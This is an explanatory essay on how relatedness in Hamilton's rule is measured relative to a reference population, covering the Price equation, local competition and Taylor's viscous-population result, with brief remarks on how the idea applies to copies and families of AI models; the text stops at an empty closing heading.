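# Relatedness in Hamilton's rule as similarity relative to a population, and what it implies for AI systems

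## What do Hamilton's rule and relatedness mean?

Hamilton's rule describes when natural selection favours a behaviour that changes how much others reproduce. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked it out in the early 1960s, and biologists now usually write it as rb > c. The actor is the individual that performs the behaviour, and the recipient is the one it helps or harms. In the rule, c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is the relatedness between them, meaning how much more likely the recipient is than an average competitor to carry the actor's genes.

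Most people first learn of r as a number from a family tree, one-half for a brother and one-eighth for a cousin. Those numbers depend on an assumption about who counts as unrelated. The assumption is easy to overlook in animals with ordinary families, but less so in AI systems, because many share designs and training data and some are exact duplicates of one another.

### Genes, fitness and altruism

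A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences some trait, and an allele is one version of a gene. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* describes how an individual inherits two alleles, one from each parent, for any place in the genome where versions differ. So 100 animals have 200 alleles at that place, and if 60 of the 200 are one particular version, that version has an allele frequency of 0.3. *Gene Frequency*, an entry in the US government medical vocabulary MeSH, defines this proportion within a breeding population, so the same allele can be common in one population and rare in another.

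Natural selection changes these frequencies when carriers of one allele leave more offspring than carriers of another. In biology, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to have. Hamilton counted only offspring that reach adulthood.

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and raises the recipient's. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so an insect can be an altruist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, since they raise the queen's offspring and have none of their own.

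Behaviour like this seems like it should disappear. A vervet monkey that calls out when it sees a predator draws the predator's attention to itself, while a monkey that keeps quiet hears the others' warnings without taking that risk. The quiet monkeys should leave more offspring, and after enough generations no monkeys should call.

### The rule and a worked example

But the beneficiaries may carry the same allele as the helper. If they carry it more often than other members of the population do, the allele can gain more copies through them than it loses through the helper.

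Suppose a rare allele makes its carrier give up one offspring to help a full sibling. That offspring would have had a one-half chance of inheriting the allele, so giving it up means an average loss of half a copy. The sibling has a one-half chance of carrying the allele, and if it does, each of its extra offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting it. Each extra offspring therefore adds a quarter of a copy on average. Two extra offspring exactly replace the lost half copy, while three add three-quarters of a copy, so the allele spreads.

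The chance of passing an allele from parent to offspring appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels, leaving only the siblings' relatedness, r = 1/2. With c = 1, the condition rb > c becomes b/2 > 1, so the benefit b must exceed 2.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, put the condition as a ratio: the benefit divided by the cost must exceed 1/r. He illustrated it with creatures whose genes strictly determine what they do. Such a creature would never die to save one other individual, but it would die to save more than two brothers, or more than four half-brothers, or more than eight first cousins. The same arithmetic puts a limit on selfishness. Taking from a full sibling pays only if the taker can use at least half of what the sibling loses, while from a half sibling a quarter is enough. (Harming another at a cost to oneself, which biologists call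 spite, needs separate treatment.)

Animals don't have to recognise their relatives or calculate r for kin selection to work. Relatives often live close together, so a habit of helping whoever is nearby can be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cuckoos exploit such a habit by laying their eggs in the nests of other birds, which feed the young they find there.

Biologists have also tested the rule with measurements from wild animals. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* covers a songbird in which some adults help other pairs raise a brood. Helpers had an average relatedness of 0.16 to the chicks, far below the 0.5 for siblings. Helping lowered a helper's survival rate by 0.23, equivalent to a loss of 0.0287 in the study's units of genetic contribution. A helper raised the rate at which chicks survived to join the population by 0.062, in broods of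 about nine, and slightly improved the father's survival. Multiplied by relatedness, these gains come to a little under 0.05, which is more than the loss of 0.0287. The rule therefore holds here, though the benefit to any one chick is small.

Researchers have long disputed how generally the rule holds. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen notes that published positions range from the claim that it almost never holds to the claim that it is as general as natural selection. Much of the dispute is about what b and c mean when the effects of several individuals' behaviour don't simply add up. When they do add up, and each act has the same effect regardless of what the others do, van Veelen reports a consensus that the classical rule works. The example above meets these conditions.

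### Identity by descent

In his 1964 paper, Hamilton calculated r from family trees, using a coefficient that the geneticist Sewall Wright had already defined. This coefficient measures only identity by descent. Two gene copies are identical by descent if both come from one copy in a shared ancestor. Two copies can have the same DNA sequence without being identical by descent, because each may have come down through a different line.

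At a given place in the genome, both, one or neither of a relative's two gene copies may be identical by descent with the actor's, meaning that they come from the same ancestral copies. Hamilton's r is the probability that both are, plus half the probability that one is. This is the expected fraction of the relative's genes that are identical by descent with the actor's.

For full siblings, r is 1/2. If the mother's two copies of a gene are A and B, the father's are C and D, and the actor inherited A and C, then a sibling is equally likely to have A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. In these four cases the sibling shares two, one, one and zero copies with the actor, an average of one out of two.

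Half siblings have only one parent in common, so they can share at most one of their two copies at each place. They share it with probability one-half, so r is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For first cousins, a gene in the actor has a one-half chance of having come from the parent who links the two families. That parent's sibling carries a replica with probability one-half and passes it to the cousin with probability one-half, so r is 1/8.

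| Relative of the actor | r | Benefit that exactly repays a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 1 |
| Full sibling, parent or offspring | 1/2 | 2 |
| Half sibling, grandparent or grandchild | 1/4 | 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 8 |
| Individual with negligible kinship | 0 | no benefit is large enough |

These coefficients are expected values. At any single place in the genome, two full siblings may match completely or not at all, as when one has A and C and the other has B and D. These differences mostly average out over the whole genome. *Estimation of Molecular Pairwise Relatedness in Autopolyploid Crops* cites a standard deviation of about 0.04 for human full siblings. Hamilton cautioned that the coefficients apply strictly only to genes that are not under selection. For genes under selection, he offered them as a good approximation as long as selection is slow.

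A recipient can also be likely to carry the actor's genes for reasons other than kinship. In the 1970s Hamilton replaced the family-tree coefficient with a more general statistical one, which later biologists write as a regression.

### Inclusive fitness

An individual's offspring count leaves out its effects on relatives, so Hamilton defined a broader measure called inclusive fitness. It is the individual's own reproduction, minus the effects of others' help or harm, plus the individual's effects on others' reproduction, each multiplied by r.

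Suppose a bird would raise four chicks if it neither gave nor received help. Its neighbours' help adds one. It helps its sister, and as a result raises one fewer chick itself while the sister raises three more. The bird ends up with four chicks of its own. Its inclusive fitness excludes the chick added by its neighbours' help, which leaves three, and includes half of the sister's three extra chicks, for a total of 4.5. If the bird had not helped its sister, the total would have been 4. The difference of one-half is rb − c, with r = 1/2, b = 3 and c = 1, so in a case like this a behaviour satisfies Hamilton's rule exactly when it raises inclusive fitness.

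An individual's inclusive fitness includes only the offspring that its own behaviour brought about. People often mistakenly add up all the offspring of all its relatives. The chick that the neighbours' help produced is subtracted from the individual's total because it already counts towards the neighbours' totals.

Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with critics that this bookkeeping makes sense only if each organism's reproduction can be split into separate parts, each caused by a single actor. Real populations are unlikely to meet that condition exactly. Birch argues that they come close when selection is weak in a particular way, and that Hamilton thought this kind of selection was responsible for building complex adaptations.

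### Terms for AI systems

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The models that matter most here are large language models, which take in and produce text.

Those adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers choose the model's architecture beforehand. It determines how the weights are laid out and how the program combines them with an input to produce an output. Two models can have the same architecture and quite different weights.

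Training data is the material used to set a model's weights during training. For a language model, it is mostly text. Fine-tuning means training a working model further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples, and it often changes the weights only slightly.

A model family is a group of models derived from the same developer's base models (the models before fine-tuning) and the same training process. A copy is a running instance of a model with the same weights as another instance. When thousands of people use one chatbot at once, many copies of its model may be running. They can give different answers because each is working on a different conversation.

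### Where the family tree begins

Giving two copies of a model the clone's value of 1 from the table above, and two members of a model family a lower value, raises a difficulty that already exists in biology. The difficulty arises even before the large question of whether Hamilton's rule applies to AI models at all.

Relatedness calculated from a family tree depends on where the tree starts, because the individuals in its first generation have to be treated as unrelated. If a breeding record starts with two pairs of wild-caught birds, a chick of one pair and a chick of the other have an r of 0. If the two mothers are later found to be full sisters, the chicks count as first cousins, with an r of 1/8. The chicks' genes haven't changed, but the record now starts a generation earlier.

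Better records don't solve this problem. Parreira, Pečnerová and colleagues (2025) point out in *Q&A*, an article on inbreeding for conservation biologists, that all copies of a gene trace back to common ancestors, given enough time. If we trace them back that far, everybody is identical by descent with everybody else, and the measure no longer separates a brother from a stranger. We have to stop somewhere earlier, and they describe the choice of reference population as always arbitrary. No absolute measure of shared descent exists, and the first of Weir and Goudet's (2026) five recommendations to geneticists in *Allelic association analyses* is to state that any such measure is relative to some reference set.

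Hamilton's paper already contained the beginnings of this idea. He divided the effect of helping a relative into two parts. A fraction r of it multiplies genes that the relative shares with the actor by descent. The remaining 1 − r multiplies other genes in the proportions already found in the gene pool, so it doesn't affect which allele becomes more common. A recipient with an r of 0 can therefore share much of its DNA with the actor, but it is no more likely to carry the actor's alleles than a random draw from the pool. Hamilton could leave the choice of pool implicit because he was writing about animals living among their own species. In any other case, and in some of those too, we have to specify whose genes make up the pool, because that determines which recipients have an r of 0.

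## Why is relatedness measured against an average?

Members of a species share more than 99% of their genes. If r were the fraction of genes that two individuals share, it would be close to 1 for everybody, and Hamilton's rule would predict that selection favours helping strangers almost as readily as brothers. The biologist Richard Dawkins described roughly this objection in 1979, paraphrasing the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who had criticised kin selection a year earlier in *American Psychologist*.

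Washburn objected that biologists often say a parent and its offspring share half their genes, when the two share nearly all of them and the one-half applies only to genes in which the parents differ. He was right about the genetics, since a person's genome differs from a standard reference genome by only about 0.6%. Humans and chimpanzees also share far more than half their genes, so if r were the fraction of genes shared, Hamilton's rule would imply that people should make large sacrifices for chimpanzees.

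Selection depends on what a gene does, and two identical genes do the same thing whether or not they came from a recent shared ancestor. This is why the common reply that r counts only genes that are identical by descent doesn't work. Whether two genes count as identical by descent also depends on where the family tree starts.

Dawkins gave a better answer in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*. In a population where every animal helps whoever it meets, every recipient carries the gene for universal helping, so the gene does seem to benefit copies of itself, as Washburn's argument suggests. But suppose a few animals have a rival version of the gene that makes them help only their relatives. The universal helpers' aid goes to both types, while the kin helpers' aid goes to animals that are especially likely to be kin helpers too. The kin-helping version therefore spreads and universal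 helping becomes rarer, even if all these animals are identical in every other gene.

### Deriving the rule from the Price equation

We can make this argument exact with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Suppose each individual has one copy of a gene and passes it unchanged to all its offspring. Let p be an individual's gene value, which is 1 if the individual carries the helping allele and 0 if it doesn't. The population average of p, written p̄, is then the allele's frequency. Let w be an individual's number of offspring, and w̄ the population average of w.

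A carrier adds w carriers to the next generation and a non-carrier adds none, so the average number of carriers that each individual adds is the average of w × p. Dividing this by the average number of offspring gives the allele's new frequency:

new frequency = average(w × p) / w̄

If we subtract the old frequency p̄ from both sides and multiply through by w̄, we get

w̄ × (change in p̄) = average(w × p) − w̄ × p̄

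Statisticians call the right-hand side the covariance of w and p, or cov(w, p). It is positive when carriers have more offspring than average and negative when they have fewer. Price's full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their offspring, but this term is zero here because offspring inherit the gene unchanged. Frank (1997), in *Multivariate Analysis of Correlated Selection and Kin Selection*, notes that ignoring this term also requires a gene's average effect to stay the same from one generation to the next, and that effect can change when the environment does.

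The next step is to say how fitness depends on the gene. Each individual has a partner, whose gene value is p′. A carrier pays a cost c, and anyone whose partner is a carrier gains a benefit b:

w = baseline − c × p + b × p′

Now we work out the covariance of each part with p. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it contributes nothing. The cost contributes −c times the covariance of p with itself, which is the variance of p, or var(p), a measure of how much individuals differ. The benefit contributes b × cov(p′, p). Adding these up and taking var(p) outside the brackets gives

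w̄ × (change in p̄) = var(p) × (rb − c), where r = cov(p′, p) / var(p)

As long as some individuals carry the allele and others don't, var(p) is positive, so the allele becomes more common exactly when rb > c. CSHL Press' *Hamilton's Rule*, a set of online notes to a textbook on evolution, derives the rule the same way for traits that depend on many genes.

Suppose sixteen animals are in eight pairs. In three pairs both animals carry the allele, in three neither does, and in the other two only one does. Six of the eight carriers have a carrier as a partner, and so do two of the eight non-carriers. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) defines r for a yes-or-no trait like this one as the difference between those two proportions, which is 6/8 − 2/8 = 1/2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the same result, 0.125/0.25 = 1/2.

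Suppose the baseline is 2 offspring, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3. A carrier has 4 offspring if its partner is a carrier and 1 if not, while a non-carrier has 5 or 2. The carriers produce 26 offspring in total and the non-carriers 22, so the allele's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.54. The two non-carriers with carrier partners have the most offspring each, but there are too few of them to stop the allele from spreading. If we lower the benefit to 2, each group produces 20 offspring and the frequency stays at 0.5. This is the break-even benefit for full siblings, though we haven't assumed that these animals are siblings.

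Covariance over variance is the slope of a regression line, the straight line that best predicts a partner's gene value from an individual's own. Anything that brings carriers of the gene together makes the slope steeper, and the derivation does not require them to share a family tree. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) list some causes other than kinship, including genes that move between microbes, but they say kinship is still the most common cause in practice.

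The notes from CSHL Press also show how to calculate the slope from a pedigree when animals have two copies of each gene. Let F be the probability that an individual's own two copies are identical by descent, and G the probability that a copy drawn from the individual is identical by descent to one drawn from its partner. Then r is 2G/(1 + F). For full siblings whose parents are unrelated, G is 1/4 and F is 0, so r is 1/2.

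The equation above adds up the help each individual receives, while inclusive fitness adds up the help it gives. Birch and Okasha report that the two methods generally predict the same behaviours will evolve. Frank describes a case where they differ. If an altruist is helped by neighbours of another species, it still has more offspring because of them, and the equation includes this effect. Inclusive fitness leaves it out because it gives no weight to help between genetically unrelated individuals.

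### Subtracting the average

We can write the same r in terms of absolute similarity. Let Q be the probability that an individual and its partner have matching genes, and Q̄ the probability that two genes drawn at random from the population match. Then

r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

To see why, let P be the probability that both partners carry the allele. The probability that neither does is 1 − 2p̄ + P, so Q is 1 − 2p̄ + 2P. For random draws P would be p̄², so Q̄ is 1 − 2p̄ + 2p̄². Then Q − Q̄ is 2(P − p̄²), which is twice the covariance, and 1 − Q̄ is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is twice the variance. The twos cancel when we divide, so (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄) is the covariance over the variance. In the example with sixteen animals, six of the eight pairs match, so Q is 0.75. Q̄ is 0.5, and r is 0.25/0.5, or 1/2 again.

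The formula resolves Washburn's objection. Suppose strangers' genes match at 99.5% of places in the genome and full siblings' genes at 99.75%. The difference is only 0.25 percentage points, but that is half the gap between strangers and a perfect match, so r is still 1/2.

The allele's frequency doesn't affect relatedness either. A full sibling's gene has a one-half chance of being a copy of the actor's by descent, and otherwise it is effectively a random draw from the population. If the actor carries an allele with a frequency of 0.9, a stranger carries it with probability 0.9 and a sibling with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. At a frequency of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.1 for a stranger and 0.55 for a sibling.

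| Allele frequency | Chance that a stranger carries it | Chance that a carrier's full sibling does | r of the stranger | r of the sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined |

A stranger with a 90% chance of carrying the actor's allele still has a relatedness of zero because, as Hamilton pointed out, helping strangers multiplies genes in the proportions already found in the gene pool.

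Suppose a population of 1,000 has 900 carriers. A carrier gives up five offspring, all of which would have carried the allele, so that a stranger can have ten more. Nine of those ten will carry it on average. The population now has 904 carriers out of 1,005, and the frequency has fallen slightly below 0.9. If the carrier had helped a full sibling instead, 9.5 of the ten would carry the allele on average, which makes 904.5 out of 1,005, or exactly 0.9. The benefit was twice the cost, so this is the break-even point for r = 1/2. (The example assumes that the ten extra offspring don't take the places of others, which is often false when competition is local.)

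Alan Grafen's 1985 paper *A geometric view of relatedness* shows this as a picture. A line from 0 to 1 represents the possible gene values, and three points on it mark the population's average, the actor's value and the recipient's expected value. Relatedness, r, is the fraction of the way from the average to the actor at which the recipient lies. If the gene's frequency is 0.9, the average is at 0.9, the actor is at 1 and a sibling is halfway between them at 0.95, so r is 1/2. If the frequency is 0.1, the sibling is at 0.55, again halfway between the average and the actor. A stranger is at the average, so r is 0.

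Extra offspring move the population's average along the line towards their parent's position, in proportion to the parent's distance from the average. When the actor gives up c offspring, the average moves away from the actor in proportion to c times the actor's distance from it. When the recipient gains b offspring, the average moves back in proportion to b times a fraction r of that distance. The net movement is towards the actor when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. If the recipient is on the opposite side of the average from the actor, r is negative.

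By the late 1970s, several biologists had worked out formulas for relatedness that had no obvious connection to one another or to Hamilton's original coefficients. In *Coefficients of relatedness in sociobiology*, Michod and Hamilton (1980) worried that this would make people distrust Hamilton's rule. They showed that the formulas from five of the reports that proposed them were all the same quantity.

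### When everyone carries the gene

In the last row of the table, r is undefined. If everybody carries an allele, Q and Q̄ are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. The regression has the same problem, because when all the points are in one place, a line through them can have any slope.

The Price equation still gives a definite answer, though. If p is the same for everyone, its covariance with anything is zero, so the allele's frequency can't change. This is true for any b and c, even if fitness depends on the gene in a much more complicated way than the equation above assumes. The allele might make every animal in the population far better or worse off, but selection within the population would have no variation in p to act on. The same would be true of a population made up entirely of exact copies of one AI model.

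Most of the genome that strangers share is like this, so it can't produce selection for universal helping, or for anything else, until a mutation creates an alternative. Then r has a value again, even if nearly everyone still carries the old version. At a frequency of 0.99 a full sibling's r is 1/2, the same as in the table. Selection is much slower, though, because the change in frequency is proportional to var(p), which is 0.25 when half the population carries the allele and about 0.01 when 99% does.

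### Does the general rule explain anything?

Biologists largely agree about r, but they still argue about b and c. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson claimed in *Nature* that the rule almost never holds, and 137 researchers signed a rebuttal the following March. In *The genetical theory of kin selection* (2011), Gardner, West and Wild defended the rule as fully general, arguing that critics had mistaken the parameters of particular models for b and c, and genetic similarity or family relationship for r.

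Birch and Okasha think each side was right about a different version of the rule. In the version that Nowak and his co-authors attacked, b and c are fixed payoffs, so the rule is exact only for effects that are additive. In the version that Gardner, West and Wild defended, b and c are regression slopes, recalculated for each population, and the rule is always true. Most working biologists instead use an approximation that is good when selection is weak.

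Boyd and Schonmann (2019), in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions*, recall that Boyd sat next to Hamilton at a conference in 1982, when population geneticists were heavily criticising Hamilton's rule. Hamilton told him he was quite happy if the rule held only for weak selection and additive effects.

An example from van Veelen's 2018 paper shows how much the two exact versions can differ. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0.1 and the defector gets 3.1. Suppose cooperators are rare and r is 0.75, so that three-quarters of them have a cooperating partner. Cooperators then average 2.275 and defectors average 2, so cooperation spreads.

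One way to measure b and c is to see what happens when one individual in a pair of defectors starts cooperating. It loses 1.9, which is c, and its partner gains 1.1, which is b. Since r can't be more than 1 in this model, rb can't exceed c, and the rule wrongly predicts that cooperation will fail. The regression method instead fits the best straight-line formula to everyone's fitness. This gives a b of about 1.87 and a c of about 1.13, and rb − c exactly equals the cooperators' real advantage, 0.275.

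However, the regression's "benefit" and "cost" change along with r when the pattern of who meets whom changes. If only half the cooperators have a cooperating partner, the regression gives a b of 1.7 and a c of 1.3, even though the payoffs are the same as before. It still correctly predicts that cooperation will now fail.

Nowak and his colleagues objected that b and c in the general rule depend on the whole population rather than on the individual's behaviour, so the rule has no explanatory power. Birch and Okasha accept part of this objection, since in some models raising relatedness also raises the ratio of cost to benefit, which makes cooperation less likely to evolve. But they think a rule can explain without predicting well, by showing what apparently different models have in common. The harder question is whether b and c describe what a behaviour causes or only what it is correlated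 with. Birch and Okasha say that no general theory settles when a regression slope can be read as a cause. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, expects arguments of this kind, because there is always more than one way to divide a total effect into causes.

Van Veelen concludes that a field study can't test Hamilton's rule if it measures the benefit b and the cost c by regression, because no possible result would count against the rule. If we explain an animal's fitness by its own behaviour and its siblings' behaviour, and then add its cousins' behaviour, our estimates of b and c will usually change. The rule holds for both sets of estimates, and would hold even if neither described the animals correctly.

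In his 2025 *eLife* paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen simulated 27,500 parents whose expected number of offspring depended only on the square of their gene value. Fitting a straight line gave a slope of 0.984, though the true linear effect was zero. The Price equation still held exactly with this wrong slope. When he added a squared term to the formula, the estimated linear and squared effects were 0.040 and 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1.

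There is therefore a family of rules like Hamilton's, each with a different formula for fitness, and all of them are always true. Van Veelen proposes using ordinary statistics to choose the formula that fits the data. One sign of a good choice is that its costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary *eLife* published alongside the paper, gives an example in which help has both a linear and a squared effect on reproduction. Two products then replace rb, each with its own benefit and its own measure of how helpers are grouped.

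The referees of van Veelen's paper mostly discussed how new the work was. In a report that *eLife* published with the paper, one of them traced both approaches to the biologist David Queller. In *Kinship, reciprocity and synergism in the evolution of social behaviour* (1985), Queller kept b and c fixed and added terms for non-additive effects. In 1992 he kept the simple rule and redefined b and c as regression slopes, and most kin selection theorists adopted this second approach. *eLife* first assessed van Veelen's work as "valuable" but "not entirely new", then called it a landmark after revision.

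Van Veelen's result probably doesn't close the whole debate, though he says in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *The science of sacrifice*, that it does. He has shown that the simple rule isn't special for being always true, since its rivals are always true as well. But Gardner, West and Wild already knew that their b and c vary with the population, as Boyd and Schonmann point out, and valued the rule for bringing many models under one principle. A proof that other general rules exist doesn't show that this one fails to unify those models. Van Veelen's approach does seem clearly better for predicting what will happen in a particular population.

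The dispute doesn't undermine relatedness itself. In van Veelen's example with siblings and cousins, the costs and benefits depend on which relatives we include, but the relatedness of siblings stays the same. The dispute does show that r may not be enough information, because it gives the average number of fellow carriers around a carrier, and sometimes the average isn't what matters.

Boyd and Schonmann analyse a joint project that succeeds only if enough members of a group contribute. Suppose groups have five members, a project needs four contributors, and contributors are rare in the population. In one population, every contributor has exactly one other contributor in its group. In another, a quarter of contributors are in groups made up entirely of contributors, and the rest are the only contributors in their groups. In both populations, an average of a quarter of a contributor's companions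 are contributors, so r is 1/4. In the first population, no project succeeds, so contributing dies out. In the second, a quarter of contributors benefit, so contributing spreads if the benefit is more than four times the cost.

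## Which population should the average be taken over?

In the earlier example of 1,000 animals, a helper gave up five offspring and a stranger had ten more, so the population grew by five. Most populations can't keep growing, because food or nest sites run out. An extra animal that survives to breed then takes another animal's place, and whether selection favors helping depends partly on which animal loses its place. We should therefore take the average over the individuals that lose places when the recipient gains them.

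The scale of competition is how locally individuals compete for places. If a bird's extra chicks scatter across a country and settle wherever they find a vacancy, they displace average members of the population, and the formula from the previous section is right without changes. If they all settle in the wood where they hatched, they displace birds from that wood, many of which may be the helper's relatives.

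### Counting the places

Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, start from a population with a fixed number of places. An act lowers the actor's fitness by C, changes the recipient's by B, and changes the fitness of the secondary recipients, who gain or lose through competition, by a total of B̂. If fitness means the number of offspring that survive to adulthood, one individual's gain is always another's loss, so

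−C + B + B̂ = 0

Next we multiply each effect by the absolute similarity between the actor and whoever experiences it. This is 1 for the actor itself, Q for the recipient and Q̂ for the average competitor. Selection favours the act if

−C + QB + Q̂B̂ > 0

The first equation tells us that B̂ is C − B. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

(Q − Q̂)B > (1 − Q̂)C

and dividing by 1 − Q̂ gives Hamilton's rule, RB > C, with

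R = (Q − Q̂) / (1 − Q̂)

This is the earlier formula with the competitors' average in place of the population average. Like most results in this field, it assumes weak selection and additive effects.

Suppose the recipient is a full sibling, so Q is 1/2 if we count similarity to strangers as 0. If the sibling's extra offspring displace only strangers, R is 1/2 as usual. If half of the displaced individuals are as similar to the actor as a full sibling is, Q̂ is 1/4 and R falls to 1/3, so the benefit must exceed three times the cost. If all of them are that similar, R is 0.

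R can also rise without any change in the two individuals. In *Sperm Sociality*, Pizzari and Foster (2008) discuss competition among sperm to fertilise a female's eggs. Two sperm from one male have a one-half chance of carrying the same copy of a gene. If the female has mated only once, this is true of every pair of competitors, so R is 0. Suppose she also mates with an unrelated male that contributes equally many sperm. A sperm's average similarity to its competitors falls to 1/4, and R between two sperm of the first male becomes (1/2 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4), or 1/3. A gene that makes sperm help others from the same male could now spread. Pizzari and Foster add that if sperm behaviour harmed the female, competition with sperm in other females would also matter, and R would change again.

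### When the recipient leaves

In one of Krupp and Maciejewski's examples, an actor can help a close relative whose Q is 0.8, but their neighbours are just as similar to the actor. Q̂ is then also 0.8, so R is 0 and selection doesn't favour any sacrifice, however large the benefit.

Suppose the recipient moves away after receiving the help and competes among strangers, while the actor stays at home. The formula above uses only one Q̂, but there are now two groups of competitors. The places the actor gives up go to its neighbours, whose similarity to it is 0.8. The places the recipient gains come from its new neighbours, whose similarity to the actor is 0.

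We therefore need an average for each group. Let Q̂a be the actor's similarity to its own neighbours and Q̂r its similarity to the recipient's neighbours. The actor's neighbours gain C and the recipient's neighbours lose B, so selection favours the act if

−C + QB + Q̂aC − Q̂rB > 0

which rearranges to RB > C with

R = (Q − Q̂r) / (1 − Q̂a)

In the example, R is (0.8 − 0)/(1 − 0.8), or 4, so selection favours helping even when the actor loses almost four times what the recipient gains.

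R is 4 here because the actor's kin recover most of what it gives up, not because the recipient is more like the actor than the actor is like itself. Suppose the actor loses 3 and the recipient gains 1. The actor's neighbours take over the three places, which is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to the actor's genes, so the real loss is only 0.6. The recipient's gain is worth 0.8 and the strangers' loss counts as zero, which leaves a net gain of 0.2. With a single average, R can't exceed 1 because Q can't exceed 1.

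Something like this may happen in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When its cells starve, they gather with their kin, and some form a sterile stalk while others become spores. Krupp and Maciejewski suggest that the cells that stay behind may be sacrificing themselves for cells that will reproduce elsewhere.

Krupp and Maciejewski also model the idea in a population divided into islands with ten breeders each, where winged individuals leave and wingless ones stay. They compare fifteen situations, which differ in who has wings and in what actors can tell about wings and kinship. Sacrifices larger than the benefit evolve in three of them. Two involve a wingless actor helping a winged recipient, and the third involves harming. Even in these cases, neighbours have to be very similar. If actors can see wings but can't recognise kin, the model's formulas imply that such sacrifices evolve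 only when no more than about one individual in forty leaves its island, assuming that each extra unit of help requires a larger sacrifice than the last. Krupp and Maciejewski expect the right conditions to be rare.

### Taylor's cancellation

Hamilton suggested in 1964 that altruism should evolve easily in what he called viscous populations, where organisms stay near their birthplace and so live among relatives. But these relatives are also their competitors, which works against altruism. In a computer simulation by David Wilson and two colleagues, the two effects seemed to balance exactly. Taylor (1992) then worked out which effect is stronger in *Altruism in viscous populations*.

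In Taylor's simplest model, asexual females live on patches with N breeding places each. An altruist has c fewer offspring herself and adds b offspring in total, shared equally among all N females on her patch, herself included. (The small letters count offspring born, before they compete.) Each offspring stays on the patch with probability s and otherwise leaves for a distant patch where it has no relatives. The offspring on each patch then compete for its N places.

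Let Q be the similarity between a female and an average offspring born on her patch, with strangers counting as 0. The altruist's act adds b offspring with an average similarity of Q and removes c of her own, which have a similarity of 1. Of the b − c extra offspring, a fraction s stay, and each of these displaces a competitor. That competitor was born on the patch with probability s, so its average similarity to the altruist is sQ. The total effect is

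−c + bQ − s²(b − c)Q

When fewer offspring leave, Q rises, which makes the help more valuable and the displacement more costly. To see that these changes cancel, consider the help that reaches one other female on the patch. She and the altruist were both born there with probability s², and if so their similarity is Q, so on average it is s²Q. Each extra offspring she has stays with probability s and displaces a competitor whose average similarity is sQ, so the loss is also s²Q. The gain and the loss are equal for any s. Helping the other females therefore makes no difference to whether the trait spreads, and only the altruist's own share of the benefit is left to set against her cost. The trait spreads if

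b/N > c

A female who meets this condition gains more than she loses, so she isn't an altruist. The table shows a borderline case, with five females per patch, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5.

| Fraction of offspring that stay (s) | Similarity on the patch (Q) | Value of offspring added (bQ) | Value of offspring displaced | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
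| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 2.84 | 1.84 | 1 | 0 |

The added offspring are worth almost three times as much to the altruist's genes in the last row as in the first, but she is no better off. Taylor finds the same condition for sexual species.

Hamilton had seen part of the problem. According to a second paper by Taylor (1992), Hamilton mentioned in his 1964 article that altruism would spread more slowly if each group had a fixed amount of reproduction to share out, and he credited J. B. S. Haldane with making the observation in 1924. By 1971 Hamilton was describing populations as "rather hostile to altruism" if they had no long-range migration and no room for successful areas to expand.

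### What breaks the cancellation

The balance is exact only for certain life cycles, and Taylor shows that the timing of help matters. Suppose each female has k offspring, which help one another just before they disperse. The condition for helping to spread is still b/N > c, but kN individuals now share the benefit, so a helper's own share is only b/(kN). With five mothers, four offspring each, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 6, a helper gets back only 0.3, so the behaviour is truly altruistic, yet it still spreads. It does so because the helpers interact while relatives are together, and many of those they help then compete elsewhere.

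The order of births and deaths also affects whether altruism between neighbours can evolve. It can evolve when an individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, but not when a birth comes first and the newborn displaces a neighbour (Grafen and Archetti, 2008). When a death comes first, the competitors for a vacancy may live on opposite sides of it, so they are less similar to one another than immediate neighbours are.

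Taylor's model also gives every breeder the same prospects, apart from the effects of helping. In many real populations, a few individuals produce most of the next generation, which makes the population's genetic effective size smaller than its actual size. Whitlock (2011) finds that altruism can evolve under these conditions, and that it evolves more easily when the population is more viscous, which revives some of Hamilton's original idea. Taylor's result is probably best seen as a warning that high similarity between neighbours isn't enough to predict helping, and that whether helping evolves has to be worked out for each life cycle.

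### The economic neighbourhood

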